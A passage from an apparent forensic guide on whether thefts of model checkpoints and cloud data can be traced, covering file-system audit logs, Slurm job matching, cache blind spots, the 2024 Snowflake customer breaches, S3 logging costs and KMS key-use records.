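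Lustre's job statistics are off by default. When they are on, Lustre drops a job's totals after 10 minutes of inactivity. Unless a monitoring program copied the totals regularly, they will be gone before anyone suspects a break-in.

On machines without a scheduler, Lustre can build an ID from the program's name and the user number instead. A copy made with rsync would then appear as `rsync.3104`, which would stand out if the model servers normally appeared as `python3.3104`. Some of the manual's sample changelog records also include a job ID, such as `j=cp.500` for a file that user 500 created with the copy command. If OPEN records also include one, an investigator can link an opened shard directly to a job.

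### IBM Storage Scale

IBM Storage Scale, formerly called Spectrum Scale and GPFS, includes file audit logging, which administrators turn on for one file system at a time with IBM's *mmaudit command*. Each machine that serves a file operation produces its own log event, and the events cover access by root (the administrator account with full privileges) directly on a machine, according to IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging*. The system sets a retention date on the log files.

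IBM's *JSON attributes in file audit logging*, written when the product was called Spectrum Scale, lists ten kinds of event. They include OPEN and CLOSE but not READ, and no field gives the number of bytes read. An OPEN event includes the file's path, the machine's name, the user and group numbers, the process ID and the open flags, which show whether the program asked to read or write. If the machine kept a history of the programs it ran, an investigator can use the process ID, which Lustre doesn't record, to look up which program opened the shard.

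Storage Scale can log an OPEN event even when nobody reads the file's contents. IBM's *File audit logging events' descriptions* includes among its examples both `cat`, which prints a file, and `mmlsattr`, which only lists its attributes. A run of 400 OPEN events could therefore come from an administrator checking how the system stores the shards.

At one stage, IBM's file audit logging didn't record events from machines running SUSE's enterprise Linux or a non-Linux operating system, according to IBM's *Requirements, limitations, and support for file audit logging*. IBM also fixed a bug that kept events from every machine except the file system's manager out of the log (IBM's *FILE AUDIT LOGGING UNABLE TO LOG EVENTS FROM NON-FILE SYSTEM MANAGER NODES*). A log with that bug could look healthy because it still contained the manager's events. An investigator should find out which version was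 running and confirm that the log contains events from ordinary compute machines.

### WEKA and VAST

WEKA and VAST Data sell storage systems that are now common in AI clusters. WEKA's audit log resembles Lustre's. It is off by default, and administrators turn it on for the whole system, then choose which file systems and categories of operation to log. According to WEKA's *Audit and forwarding management*, the `read` category covers only directory listings, so administrators have to select `open` to record who opened a shard. WEKA always logs the first time a file is opened, but it logs later opens only if the type of access changes or the access moves to another node in the system. The log records don't include byte counts.

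WEKA also produces a LOST_AUDIT event when it may have lost records, with estimates of when the gap began and ended. None of the cloud logs has an equivalent. This event and each node's regular heartbeat message belong to the `session_management` category, so a company that didn't select that category might have gaps without warning. Each record also identifies any snapshot the user opened. A snapshot can preserve a checkpoint that somebody has deleted from the live file system.

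VAST can log read operations. VAST Data's *Audited Protocol Operations* lists a "Read Data" category that includes the READ operation of NFS, a standard protocol for shared disks, and GetObject for programs that use VAST as an object store. Each entry can include the client's address, the user number, the login name, the path and the number of bytes transferred, according to VAST Data's *Audit Log Record Attributes*. No field records the position in the file, so, as with S3, the byte totals can't prove that a reader received every part.

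VAST's settings can easily leave no record of a read. Administrators choose which categories to log, and VAST Data's *Enable Audit Logging to the Database* suggests a starting set that omits the read categories because most traffic on a busy cluster is reads. VAST keeps audit records for one hour by default. If a client fetched the example checkpoint in 1 MiB requests and VAST wrote a row for each, the download would add about 1.9 million rows.

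In versions 5.4 and 5.5, a search for object downloads can also miss them all, because the log stores the operation as `GET_OBJECT` but the documented list of operations calls it `GetObject`. VAST Data recommends listing the values that appear in the log before filtering on them. Copies fall under the category for creating and deleting files, so the suggested starting set would record an object copied within the system but not one downloaded from it.

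When a file is closed, Dell's Isilon system logs the total bytes read since the file was opened and the number of reads, according to Dell's *Isilon OneFS*. One entry per shard is therefore enough to distinguish reading the header from reading the whole file. HPE's storage software logs repeated reads of a file by one user at one address only once per interval (HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream Operations*).

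| System | Entries when someone reads a shard | Bytes read |
|---|---|---|
| Lustre | OPEN and CLOSE, if enabled | Only in job statistics |
| Storage Scale | OPEN and CLOSE | No |
| WEKA | FILEOPEN and CLOSE, if selected | No |
| VAST | Read operations, if selected | Yes, for each operation |
| Dell Isilon | An open and a close | Yes, as a total on closing |

### What auditing costs

Companies leave these logs off partly because they slow the system down. The best measurements are for Lustre. In *Feedback on RobinHood*, Buisson (2023) recalled tests from 2017 in which turning on every record type reduced metadata performance by 15 percent for creating and reading files and by 5 percent for removing them. Those figures are for a single client and an otherwise idle server. With 32 clients, the server was saturated and writing to the changelog file became the bottleneck. Buisson suggested keeping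 the changelog on a separate device or in memory for workloads that open many files.

Space is less of a problem. In the same tests, reading 10,000 files added 20,000 records, which took up 2.3 MB, and Buisson recommended allowing 125 bytes per record. Reading the 400 shards of the example checkpoint would add 800 records, or about 100 KB. Downloading the same checkpoint from S3 would produce 238,800 log entries at the default request size.

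Loading a checkpoint opens few files but reads a lot of data, so auditing should barely slow it. Auditing mainly slows other work, such as training on millions of small image files. A company whose system allows auditing by file system can therefore keep checkpoints on a separate file system and log every open there with little slowdown.

Logging on each client machine is an alternative, but it can slow the system down much more. Viswanath (2015), in *Linux audit performance impact*, reported that turning on Linux's built-in auditing cut a machine's open and close calls from 200,000 a second to 3,000. That test is old and measured little besides opening and closing files, so it exaggerates the effect on ordinary work. Client logs are also spread across the cluster, and an intruder who controls a machine may be able to alter its log.

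### Access times

When a company kept no audit log, an investigator may turn to the last access time that file systems store for each file. This is weak evidence because each file has only one, and a backup, or an investigator opening the shard to check it, can overwrite the time of a thief's read.

A read may not change the access time. Many Linux systems use a setting called relatime, which updates the access time only if it is more than a day old or earlier than the file's last modification. Suppose an inference server reads a month-old shard at 09:00 on Monday and the access time changes to 09:00. It won't change again until the first read after 09:00 on Tuesday, so it won't record a thief's read at 15:00 on Monday. Some systems use noatime, which turns the updates off completely.

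On a parallel file system, the client and the servers can also hold different access times for the same file. Lustre's list of issues for version 2.16.0 includes a test in which the access time on the client didn't match the one on the storage server. A file's owner can also set its access time to any value.

Access times are still worth collecting early, with a command that reads only metadata. If 400 shards of a checkpoint that nobody has used for months all have access times within the same half hour, some program probably read them all then. The times don't show which program, and an old access time doesn't prove that nobody has read the file since.

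### From a user number to a person

Lustre and Storage Scale identify users by number. The investigator has to look up each number in the company's account directory as it stood on the day of the read, because an administrator may have reassigned the number after an employee left. Lustre can also translate user numbers for particular groups of machines, so that user 500 on one cluster becomes user 3104 on the file system.

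Lustre accepts the user number that the client machine supplies, unless the company has set up stronger authentication such as Kerberos. Someone with root access to a machine can run programs as any user, so a record with Alice's number shows only that a program ran under her identity. The machine's login records may show who started it.

Containers make it even harder to tell who read a file. A container packages a program with its own file tree and list of users, and many containers run everything as root or as a fixed user ID chosen by whoever built the container. Jobs from twenty researchers can then all reach the file system as user 1000. Model servers usually share one service account, which causes the same problem.

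VAST can add a login name to the number if the administrator has turned that on, but the field is blank when VAST can't match the user to a name. Network addresses aren't always reliable either. Dell's *PowerScale* describes audit records that gave the wrong client address. In one case, a Windows machine at an address starting 10.226 made a deletion, but the log recorded an address starting 10.228. Before accusing the user of a particular machine, an investigator should make a test read from it and check what the log shows.

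### Matching a read to a job

The scheduler's records can often resolve a shared user number. Slurm, a scheduler that many AI clusters use, can keep an accounting database of each job's owner, the machines it ran on and its start and end times. The OPEN record above came from 10.20.3.17 at 02:17:41. If the company's inventory lists that address as the machine `gpu-117`, this command finds the jobs that were on it around that time:

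```text
sacct --allusers --nodelist=gpu-117 \
  --starttime=2026-11-14T02:10:00 --endtime=2026-11-14T02:25:00 \
  --format=JobID,User,Account,NodeList,Start,End
```

If the answer is a single job that Alice submitted, which ran from 01:55 to 04:10, the open probably came from that job, even if the file system recorded only the number 1000. The investigator can ask Alice whether the job should have loaded that checkpoint, and compare the job's script with the shards it opened.

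If several jobs shared the machine, the time alone doesn't show which one opened the file. A job ID in the changelog would, and Storage Scale's process ID might. If the scheduler had no job on the machine, something outside its control opened the file, such as a system service or a person who logged in directly. Reads like this are among the first to investigate.

A job's owner is the account that submitted it, which may be a service account that launches work for a whole team. In that case, the investigator needs the launching program's records to find the person. The clocks on the storage servers and the scheduler should agree to within a few seconds, and the investigator should convert both sets of times to the same time zone. Otherwise, the search can return the job that ran before or after the right one.

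### Reads hidden behind a cache

Some companies keep their master copies in an object store and put a faster shared file system in front of it as a cache. The first time a machine requests a shard, the cache downloads it under its own service account. The cache serves later requests for that shard itself, so they never reach the object store.

Suppose a cache downloads the example checkpoint from S3 on November 1, and 300 inference servers load it from the cache over the next two weeks. On November 14 an intruder copies it from the cache through one of the servers.

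| Event | S3 logs | The cache's audit log |
|---|---|---|
| November 1: the cache downloads 400 shards | 238,800 requests by the cache's account | Perhaps the creation of 400 files |
| November 1–14: 300 servers load the model | Nothing | Up to 120,000 opens, if enabled |
| November 14: the intruder copies the shards | Nothing | Up to 400 opens, if enabled |

An investigator who searched the S3 logs for November 13 to 15 would find no reads of the checkpoint, even if those logs were perfect. A longer search would find one complete download by an account that is supposed to download checkpoints. Neither result shows whether anybody stole the model. The investigator should treat every read by the cache's account as making another copy, and then find out who read that copy. The copy may remain in the cache even after somebody deletes the checkpoint from S3.

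If the cache runs on Lustre and all 300 servers use one user ID, its log could merge their 120,000 opens into as few as 400 entries, provided the loads overlap. The intruder's opens could disappear in the same way, since they came from the same account. Job statistics might still show that a copying program on one server had read 2 TB. If the company had turned on neither the log nor job statistics, the investigator would have only a list of machines that had the cache mounted on November 14 and the files' access times, which other servers' loads would soon overwrite.

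A proxy that forwards requests without storing anything causes a milder version of this problem. The object store receives every read, but all of them come from the proxy's address. VAST has a separate field, `true_client_ip`, for the original address of a proxied S3 request.

Some systems, including Lustre, can also cache copies of files on a client machine's local disk. Later reads of those copies don't reach the storage servers, so the servers' byte totals for a job can be much lower than the amount its programs read. An intruder who controlled such a machine could take the model from its local disk, so the investigator has to examine the machine as well as the shared storage.

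## The Snowflake customer breaches of 2024

Snowflake runs a cloud database service where companies store data in tables and analyse it with SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It automatically records its customers' logins and queries and keeps the records for a year. So when thieves copied data from many of its customers in 2024, the victims could look back at what the thieves had read.

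The thieves used stolen passwords to sign in to accounts that didn't require a second login factor, then threatened to publish the data unless the companies paid. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calls the group UNC5537.

### How many organizations lost data

On June 2, 2024, Snowflake advised customers to search their records for unusual activity. CISA's *Snowflake Recommends Customers Take Steps to Prevent Unauthorized Access* (2024), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, repeated the advice. By the time Mandiant published its findings later that month, 165 organizations had been told they were potentially exposed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted*.

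Other accounts made a stronger claim. SecurityWeek wrote that the same Mandiant report had found about 165 organizations affected. Krebs (2026), in *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions*, reported a Justice Department statement that the hackers had stolen data from at least 165 customers. Prosecutors may have had better evidence by then, since the thefts they described continued until October 2024. But someone may also have mistaken the number of customers warned for the number whose data was stolen. A customer that received a warning still had to check its own records to find out whether anyone had read its data.

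### Login history and query history

Snowflake's login history records each attempt to sign in. Rezonate, an identity security company, published search queries for Snowflake customers. The queries use the history's fields for the user name, network address, type of client program, time, outcome and error message.

Query history has an entry for nearly every SQL statement. According to Snowflake's *QUERY_HISTORY view*, each entry includes the statement's text (up to 100,000 characters), the user, the role, the start and end times, and the numbers of rows and bytes in the result. Each entry also has the ID of the login under which the statement ran. Entries can take up to 45 minutes to appear.

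Snowflake keeps these histories for 365 days, according to Snowflake's *Account Usage*. However, one lookup function goes back only seven days, and the history page on Snowflake's website doesn't show which user ran queries older than that, according to Snowflake's *Monitor query activity with Query History*. An investigator who used only these tools might think the older evidence was gone. Seeing every user's queries also requires an administrator role or equivalent privileges.

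A year of records was enough for a customer that acted on the June warning, because the thefts had begun in February. Those records have since expired, so a company that learned of its loss from the 2026 court cases would need to have saved its own copy.

### From a suspicious login to exported files

An investigation can start with the network addresses in the login history, which Datadog Security Labs recommends checking against known malicious addresses. Rezonate's search for repeated failed logins is less useful, because a thief with the right password may get in on the first attempt. A successful login from an address or program the user doesn't normally use is a better lead.

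This query takes one suspicious address and finds the successful logins from it, the statements that ran under those logins, and the tables that each statement read:

```sql
SELECT l.user_name, q.query_id, q.start_time, q.query_text,
       q.rows_written_to_result, q.bytes_written_to_result,
       q.rows_unloaded,
       a.base_objects_accessed, a.objects_modified
FROM snowflake.account_usage.login_history AS l
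JOIN snowflake.account_usage.query_history AS q
  ON q.authn_event_id = l.event_id
LEFT JOIN snowflake.account_usage.access_history AS a
  ON a.query_id = q.query_id
WHERE l.client_ip = '203.0.113.45'
  AND l.is_success = 'YES'
  AND l.event_timestamp >= '2026-11-01'
ORDER BY q.start_time;
```

The last two columns come from access history, a third record that only some customers have. The `LEFT JOIN` keeps statements that have no entry there. An investigator without access history can remove that join and identify the tables from the SQL text.

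Suppose the query returns these four statements from one invented session:

| Time | What the user did | What Snowflake logged |
|---|---|---|
| 02:17 | Listed the tables | The statement |
| 02:19 | Looked at part of `customers` | 10 rows in the result |
| 02:24 | Exported `customers` to files | 4,000,000 rows unloaded |
| 02:31 | Asked to download the files | `success` |

The export at 02:24 put the files in a stage, a holding area for files moving into or out of Snowflake. The download request followed at 02:31, but Snowflake warns that `success` for this command means only that it authorized the transfer. The investigator can show that the user exported 4 million rows and requested the files, but this entry doesn't prove that the files arrived. Similarly, a file open on Lustre doesn't prove that the user read the shard. A company deciding whether to warn its customers would have to assume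 that the thief received everything.

Thieves can also export a table straight to storage outside Snowflake. Access history records the destination's address, such as the name of an S3 bucket, and query history records the number of rows exported. Query history also records the receiving cloud provider and region, but only if the data went to a different cloud or region, so blank fields don't rule out an export to a thief's bucket in the same cloud and region.

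According to Snowflake's *QUERY_HISTORY view (Account Usage)*, an older row-count field, `rows_produced`, can include rows that Snowflake rewrote internally, so it may exceed the number of rows the statement affected. Snowflake recommends newer fields, including `rows_written_to_result`. But when someone copies a table into a new table, that field contains 1, regardless of the table's size. An investigator who ranked statements by this field would put the copy near the bottom, and would also have to search for anyone who read the new table.

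### What access history adds

Access history lists the tables and columns that each statement read. It is available only on Snowflake's Enterprise edition or higher, according to SELECT, which makes software for Snowflake customers. Like the other histories, it goes back 365 days. Entries can take up to three hours to appear.

Access history is most useful when someone reads a view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table. SELECT's example is a view called `user_sales_summary`, built from a table of users and a table of sales. The SQL text contains only the view's name, while access history lists the view and both tables. A customer on the cheaper edition would have to look up the view's definition and check that nobody had changed it since the theft.

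Access history can overstate what the user saw. According to Snowflake's *ACCESS_HISTORY view*, it can list a column that the database used to run a query even if the column isn't in the result. A query that selects names and filters them by birth date could therefore appear as a read of both. The entry also shows any masking policy that applied. Such a policy hides values from some users, so a logged read of social security numbers might have returned only asterisks.

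Access history does not record failed queries or requests to see the results of an earlier query again. Snowflake's *Access History* notes that whether a statement is recorded can also depend on how it is written. The log classes downloads from a stage as write operations, so a search of only the reads would miss them.

The gap is bigger for shared data. Snowflake customers can give each other access to tables, but only the company that queries a shared table can see the history of those queries. If thieves broke into a business partner's account and read the shared tables there, the data's owner would need the partner's records to find out.

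Snowflake customers can also let outside programs use their tables. Access history records these operations under the account the program signed in with, which is typically a service account, according to Snowflake's *Horizon Iceberg REST Catalog operations in ACCESS_HISTORY*. As with a shared AWS role, the investigator then needs the program's own records to identify the user.

### What AT&T and Ticketmaster could say

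The phone company AT&T said in a filing with the US securities regulator, which Board Cybersecurity (2024) reproduces, that thieves had copied files between April 14 and April 25, 2024. The files held records of calls and texts from about May 1 to October 31, 2022, and from January 2, 2023. The filing refers only to a "third-party cloud platform", which JD Supra, a legal publisher, identifies as Snowflake.

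The stolen AT&T records didn't include the content of calls or texts. In a letter to AT&T, US senator Chuck Grassley (2024) lists phone numbers, counts of interactions, and total call time for a day or month among the stolen data. AT&T didn't say which logs it had used. Query history could have supplied the dates of the copying, and the SQL text or AT&T's own copies of the files could have supplied the dates of the calls.

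The number of people affected remained uncertain. Grassley wrote of over 90 million, while *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions* (Krebs, 2024) gave roughly 110 million. Knowing which files the thieves took isn't enough to determine the total, partly because call records also contain the phone numbers that customers called.

The thieves kept taking files until April 25, although AT&T had learned on April 19 that someone claimed to have copied its call logs and says it began its response immediately. Query history lags by at most 45 minutes, so it could have shown the later exports on the day they happened, but this would have helped only if AT&T already knew which account to search.

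The public figure for Ticketmaster, the ticket seller, is much less specific. *26-летнему хакеру грозит до 32 лет тюрьмы за один из крупнейших взломов* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, puts the number of affected users at about 560 million. A total like that doesn't show which columns the thieves copied, and it can be based on the size of a table they could open, which may be far larger than the part they exported.

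### What customers couldn't establish

Mandiant traced every incident it handled to customers' credentials and found no evidence that the access came from a breach of Snowflake's own systems. Snowflake also denied that it had been breached. In its guidance to customers, *Detecting and Preventing Unauthorized User Access*, it blamed passwords leaked through unrelated attacks and said it knew of no flaw in its product that had caused the thefts. Disclosures about Ticketmaster, the bank Santander and the car parts retailer Advance Auto Parts had initially pointed to a breach of Snowflake itself, according to CyberInsider's *Hackers Target Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion*.

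Mandiant's finding is the best evidence on this point, but a customer couldn't have checked it from its own account histories. Those would show a login with a valid password from a strange address, but not where the thief got the password. That evidence was on the computers from which criminals had stolen passwords, and in internal Snowflake records that customers couldn't inspect. Krebs reports that Snowflake later tightened its password rules and began enforcing multi-factor authentication.

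Customers also couldn't tell what happened to the data after it left Snowflake. AT&T reportedly paid a hacker $370,000 to delete the stolen phone records. In November 2024, another member of the group posted what he claimed were AT&T call logs for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. If they were genuine, at least one copy had survived. Query history couldn't have revealed that copy, because it only records activity inside Snowflake.

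### The criminal cases

Canadian police arrested Connor Moucka, of Kitchener, Ontario, on October 30, 2024. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty in the United States to computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy. He admitted stealing the call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers. The Justice Department said the conspirators had collected over $2.5 million in ransoms, and that Moucka had threatened a second time to disclose more of at least one victim's data. The court scheduled his sentencing for October 27, 2026.

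Cameron Wagenius, a US Army soldier at the time, posted the call logs. On September 25, 2026, a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison and ordered him to pay $294,978 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts*, describes him as part of the group behind the Snowflake thefts. Court documents in his case refer to at least 10 victim organizations, compared with 165 in Moucka's.

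A third suspect, John Binns, is an American who fled the United States after prosecutors charged him over an earlier breach at T-Mobile. Krebs's sources said Binns had left a Turkish prison and become a Turkish citizen, which would protect him from extradition. Because Moucka and Wagenius both pleaded guilty, neither case went to trial, where lawyers could have challenged the victims' logs.

### How checkpoint storage compares

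Snowflake's customers had a record because Snowflake kept one by default. An AI developer that had never turned on read logging for its checkpoint bucket would have had no such record, however quickly it responded. Snowflake also kept a year of history, which would have easily covered the delay before Capital One discovered its breach.

Logging every query is easier than logging every object read, because one SQL statement can export millions of rows, while downloading one checkpoint can take hundreds of thousands of requests. Snowflake makes an exception for hybrid tables, which handle large numbers of small, fast queries. It normally summarizes short queries on these tables instead of recording each one, so customers can lose the same kind of detail as a company that keeps only CloudTrail's aggregated events.

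A query log also shows what kind of data someone requested. If someone queries the phone numbers of customers in Texas, the log shows that, whereas S3's logs would show only an object key and a number of bytes. This difference matters less for a checkpoint than for a customer database, because the developer can open its own copy of a shard and see which parameters it contains. It matters more when someone reads only part of a file, because S3 doesn't record which part.

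Row totals, like byte totals, can't show whether a user exported the same data twice. The SQL conditions may show this, but customer tables change constantly, so rerunning a statement a month later may select different rows. A finished checkpoint doesn't change, so its developer can always compare the logged bytes with the size of the original file.

S3's logs can also give better evidence of a download from a stage than Snowflake's entry does, because they record how many bytes S3 sent.

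## Investigations in which object reads were not logged

After many break-ins, investigators find that the company never recorded reads of its stored files. They work instead from records kept for other purposes, such as bills and encryption logs, or from whatever the intruder left behind. This evidence can sometimes show that data left the company, but rarely which files.

### Why read logging is off by default

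None of the main storage systems logs reads until the customer asks for it:

| Log | On by default? | What the customer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail data events | No | Each event, plus storage |
| S3 server access logs | No | Storage only |
| Google Data Access logs | No | Volume of log data |
| Azure resource logs | No | Volume of log data, with cheaper storage as files |
| Lustre changelog | No | Slower file operations and some disk space |

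Google leaves Data Access logs off by default because they can be quite large, according to its documentation. In tecRacer's *CloudTrail Data Events*, a cloud consultant writes that AWS leaves data events off by default because logging every access would make the logs larger and bring little benefit in most cases. A provider that turned these logs on for everyone would also have to absorb the cost or bill customers for something they hadn't requested.

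The consultant was writing after an investigation in which the intruder had access to every S3 bucket in the client's account, and nobody could check what the intruder had downloaded because object reads aren't logged by default. This lack of logs seems to be common. *Aren't AWS Cloud Investigations the same as On-Prem?*, a blog post by a security practitioner, reports that many of the writer's peers at other companies don't pay for data events. The writer thinks a company with only management events has to tell its lawyers to assume that the intruder took every object they had permission to list.

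### What it costs to log a checkpoint

AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events, with no free allowance. At the default request size, one full read of the trillion-parameter checkpoint takes 238,800 requests, so logging it costs about $0.24. If 2,000 servers each load the checkpoint once, logging costs about $478.

Logging reads of training data costs far more than logging reads of weights because AWS charges by the request, not by the byte. Reading 2 TB of images at 200 KB each takes 10 million requests, which cost $10 to log, about forty times as much as logging reads of 2 TB of weights. A company that makes 10 billion small reads of training data in a month would pay $10,000 to log them.

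The company also has to store the records and prepare them for analysis. The estimates below assume 2 KB per record and a storage price of $0.023 per GB a month, which CloudZero, a seller of cloud cost management software, lists for CloudTrail's extended retention. AWS's *Amazon Security Lake* lists a price of $0.035 per GB for converting logs into a format suited to analysis.

| Reads in a month | AWS's logging charge | Storage for a month | Conversion | Total |
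|---|---|---|---|---|
| One load of the checkpoint | $0.24 | $0.01 | $0.02 | $0.27 |
| 2,000 loads of the checkpoint | $478 | $22 | $33 | $533 |
| 10 billion training-data reads | $10,000 | $460 | $700 | $11,160 |

Logging everything would cost this company $11,693 for the month. Limiting the trail to the checkpoint prefix would reduce that to $533. AWS also suggests excluding frequent, low-value events such as `HeadObject`. That is a reasonable saving, although those events could be an early sign that someone is interested in the files.

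Server access logs are even cheaper because AWS doesn't charge for each entry. At roughly 600 bytes a line, the logs for 2,000 loads would take up 287 GB and cost less than $7 a month to store. These logs cover whole buckets, so the company would want to keep its training data and checkpoints in separate buckets.

Cost is therefore a reasonable argument against logging every read of training data, but a weak one against logging checkpoint reads. An extra $533 a month is negligible for a company that runs a trillion-parameter model on 2,000 servers.

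### Recommended settings

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes widely used lists of recommended cloud settings. Its AWS benchmark recommends logging both object-level writes and object-level reads, but only in Level 2, the stricter of its two profiles. A company can therefore meet Level 1, the basic profile, without any record of who downloaded its checkpoints. The Azure benchmark has also placed the logging of blob reads in Level 2, while the Google Cloud benchmark includes Data Access logs for reads in Level 1.

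Guidance written for model weights is less exact about logs. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few systems with access controls and monitoring. A developer would need read logs to do that properly, but the recommendation doesn't translate directly to the cloud.

Investigators give more practical advice. Cado Security, whose case appears below, recommends logging data events at least for sensitive data. tecRacer recommends logging them in production and security-sensitive accounts but thinks test and development accounts probably don't need it, since these shouldn't contain user data. Its advice on test and development accounts, like Google's, doesn't suit AI developers who keep checkpoints there.

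The logs also have to last until somebody discovers the break-in. tecRacer accepts a short retention period if it is longer than the expected time to discovery, while Microsoft's guidance is to keep them for at least 365 days. Capital One needed records that were 119 days old. AWS's sample schedule for CloudTrail logs keeps them for seven years but moves them to archive storage after 180 days, so an investigator looking further back has to restore them before querying them.

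### An unexplained 200 MB

Cado Security's *Case Study Continued* describes an investigation in which object reads were logged for some buckets but not for the most important one. Cado, which makes investigation software, worked on it with Invictus Incident Response. The case study doesn't name the victim or say whether the break-in was real or staged.

An intruder signed in to an AWS account with valid credentials at 21:23:20 on October 26, 2022. One of the account's buckets had server access logging turned on, and its log showed that the break-in began a minute earlier, when the intruder downloaded a file of credentials from the bucket. The evidence was a single log line with the operation GET and status 200.

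The intruder then created a new bucket and copied a file called `staff.txt` into it from a compromised server. The investigators wanted to know whether anyone had downloaded the file from the bucket. The company had turned on CloudTrail data events only for the buckets that already existed, and nobody had enabled server access logging on the new one.

As a last resort, the investigators checked the AWS bill, because AWS charges for data that leaves its cloud. The bill showed that about 200 MB had left S3 for the internet on October 26, roughly 250,000 times the size of the one file they knew about, the 802-byte `staff.txt`. The bill did not list the files or their destination. Cado concluded that someone had copied data from an S3 bucket to a destination outside AWS, and that the company should assume the intruder had taken it.

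That was a sensible assumption for the company to act on, but the bill is weak evidence of theft. Some or all of the 200 MB could have been ordinary traffic, especially since at least one bucket was open to the public. The investigators might have narrowed this down by adding up the bytes that S3 sent to the internet from the logged buckets and subtracting that total from the 200 MB. Any remainder would have had to come from somewhere unlogged. Cado doesn't describe trying this.

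The case also shows that a trail that logs only a checkpoint prefix would not record reads of shards copied to a new bucket. Excluding the training-data prefix and logging everything else is safer because it covers any bucket created later. In the example above, this costs the same $533.

### A Microsoft investigation without storage logs

Mary Asaolu (2025) of Microsoft describes a worse case in *Cloud forensics: Prepare for the worst*. A large company's security team noticed unusual outbound traffic from a virtual machine on Azure. The company hadn't set up logging for the machine's operating system or for its storage account. It also had no backups or restore points for the machine, which severely limited what investigators could preserve from its disk.

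The investigators found blobs in the storage account that looked like an intruder's tools, including programs for scanning networks and stealing passwords. But the company had no diagnostic setting for storage, so the investigators couldn't tell who had uploaded or opened the files. They worked out part of what happened but never found out how the intruder got in.

Since the tools were still there, the investigators at least had evidence of an upload. Azure keeps a creation time with each blob, which can help date an upload. A read normally leaves no such record. Azure can record when someone last accessed a blob, but only if the customer turns this on, and it updates the time at most about once a day. Like an access time on a Linux file system, this time doesn't identify the reader.

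If the stolen files had been checkpoint shards instead of an intruder's tools, the storage account would probably have looked the same before and after the theft.

### What the substitutes can identify

An investigator without read logs can look for several other records:

| Record | Object | Identity | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-use records, without S3 Bucket Keys | Yes | Yes | No |
| Key-use records, with S3 Bucket Keys | Bucket only | Role, but not every session | No |
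| AWS billing records | Bucket at best | No | Yes |
| Amazon S3's default metrics | No | No | Stored, but not sent |
| Google's default metrics | Bucket only | No | Yes |
| Azure's default metrics | Storage account only | Type of credential | Yes |
| GuardDuty findings | Usually the bucket | Yes | Not a reliable total |

### Encryption-key records

Key-use records are the best of these because they can identify both the shard and the reader. They exist only if the company encrypted its objects with keys from AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). By default, S3 encrypts objects with keys it manages itself, and reading those objects doesn't produce a KMS record.

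S3 encrypts each object with a data key, then has KMS encrypt that data key and stores the result beside the object. To return the object's contents, S3 first asks KMS to decrypt the data key. CloudTrail records this request as a `Decrypt` event that includes the identity and a piece of text called the encryption context. Without the Bucket Keys feature, the context is the object's full name, according to AWS:

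```json
"encryptionContext": {
  "aws:s3:arn": "arn:aws:s3:::example-weights/prod/model-00001-of-00400.safetensors"
}
```

AWS's sample of such a record categorizes it as "Management", so an investigator should be able to find these events in CloudTrail's free 90-day history even if the company never logged data events. S3 contacts KMS for every request, so downloading one shard in 597 pieces should produce about 597 entries.

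But a `Decrypt` event doesn't prove a download. Uploading a large object in parts also requires permission to decrypt, so the event could date from when somebody saved the checkpoint. S3 also encrypts an object's checksum, so a metadata request for the checksum may need the key. The investigator should compare the event's time with the upload time and look for hundreds of events for the same shard. The record contains no byte count, so it can't show how much of the checkpoint was read.

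Companies have a financial reason to keep fewer of these records. A post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, lists KMS requests at $0.03 per 10,000, three times the price of data events. At that rate, the KMS requests for one load of the example checkpoint cost $0.72. A company that keeps a second copy of its management events pays AWS another $2.00 per 100,000 events, or $4.78 per load. CloudTrail lets customers exclude KMS events from a trail, so the investigator should check whether the company did this.

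S3 Bucket Keys reduce the number of KMS requests by up to 99 percent, according to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*. S3 obtains one key for the bucket, keeps it for a limited time and uses it for many objects. The encryption context then contains the bucket's name but not the object's. For directory buckets, AWS also uses the bucket's name as the encryption context by default.

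S3 still fetches a bucket-level key at least once for each requester, so that CloudTrail records that the requester had access. A `Decrypt` event for `example-weights` from a role that has no reason to touch the bucket is a good lead. But S3 treats sessions of the same role with the same restrictions as one requester, and those sessions can share a bucket-level key. A thief with credentials stolen from an inference server might therefore use a key that S3 had already fetched for the legitimate servers, and leave no KMS record.

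Turning on Bucket Keys doesn't change objects already in the bucket. Reads of a checkpoint written before the change may still produce events that identify each shard, while reads of a newer one produce events that identify only the bucket. A metadata request shows whether a shard uses a Bucket Key.

Bucket Keys could save about $0.71 on each load of the example checkpoint by reducing KMS requests. Logging data events for that load would cost $0.24, so a company could replace the detail lost with those requests with a better record and still save money.

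Key-use records can also show whether an intruder read the company's logs. If the company encrypts its CloudTrail log files with a KMS key, a `Decrypt` event can identify the role that opened a particular file, as AWS's *How Amazon CloudTrail uses Amazon KMS* explains.

### Bills and usage metrics

Bills and metrics measure traffic but don't show which objects were read. In the Cado case, the investigators had a daily total for the whole S3 service. AWS's more detailed usage reports can divide traffic by bucket, operation and hour, which might have separated the traffic of the intruder's new bucket from the rest.

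S3 doesn't normally charge for transfers to a server in the same region, so a bill is an incomplete measure of what people read. But if all 2,000 inference servers are in the same region as the bucket, their loads add nothing to the charge for internet traffic, so a 2 TB download to an outside address would stand out.

The default metrics vary more between the clouds. Amazon S3 reports each bucket's size and number of objects once a day, neither of which changes when somebody reads a file. Customers have to turn on and pay for metrics that count requests and bytes downloaded. By default, Google reports the bytes sent from each bucket, broken down by type of operation.

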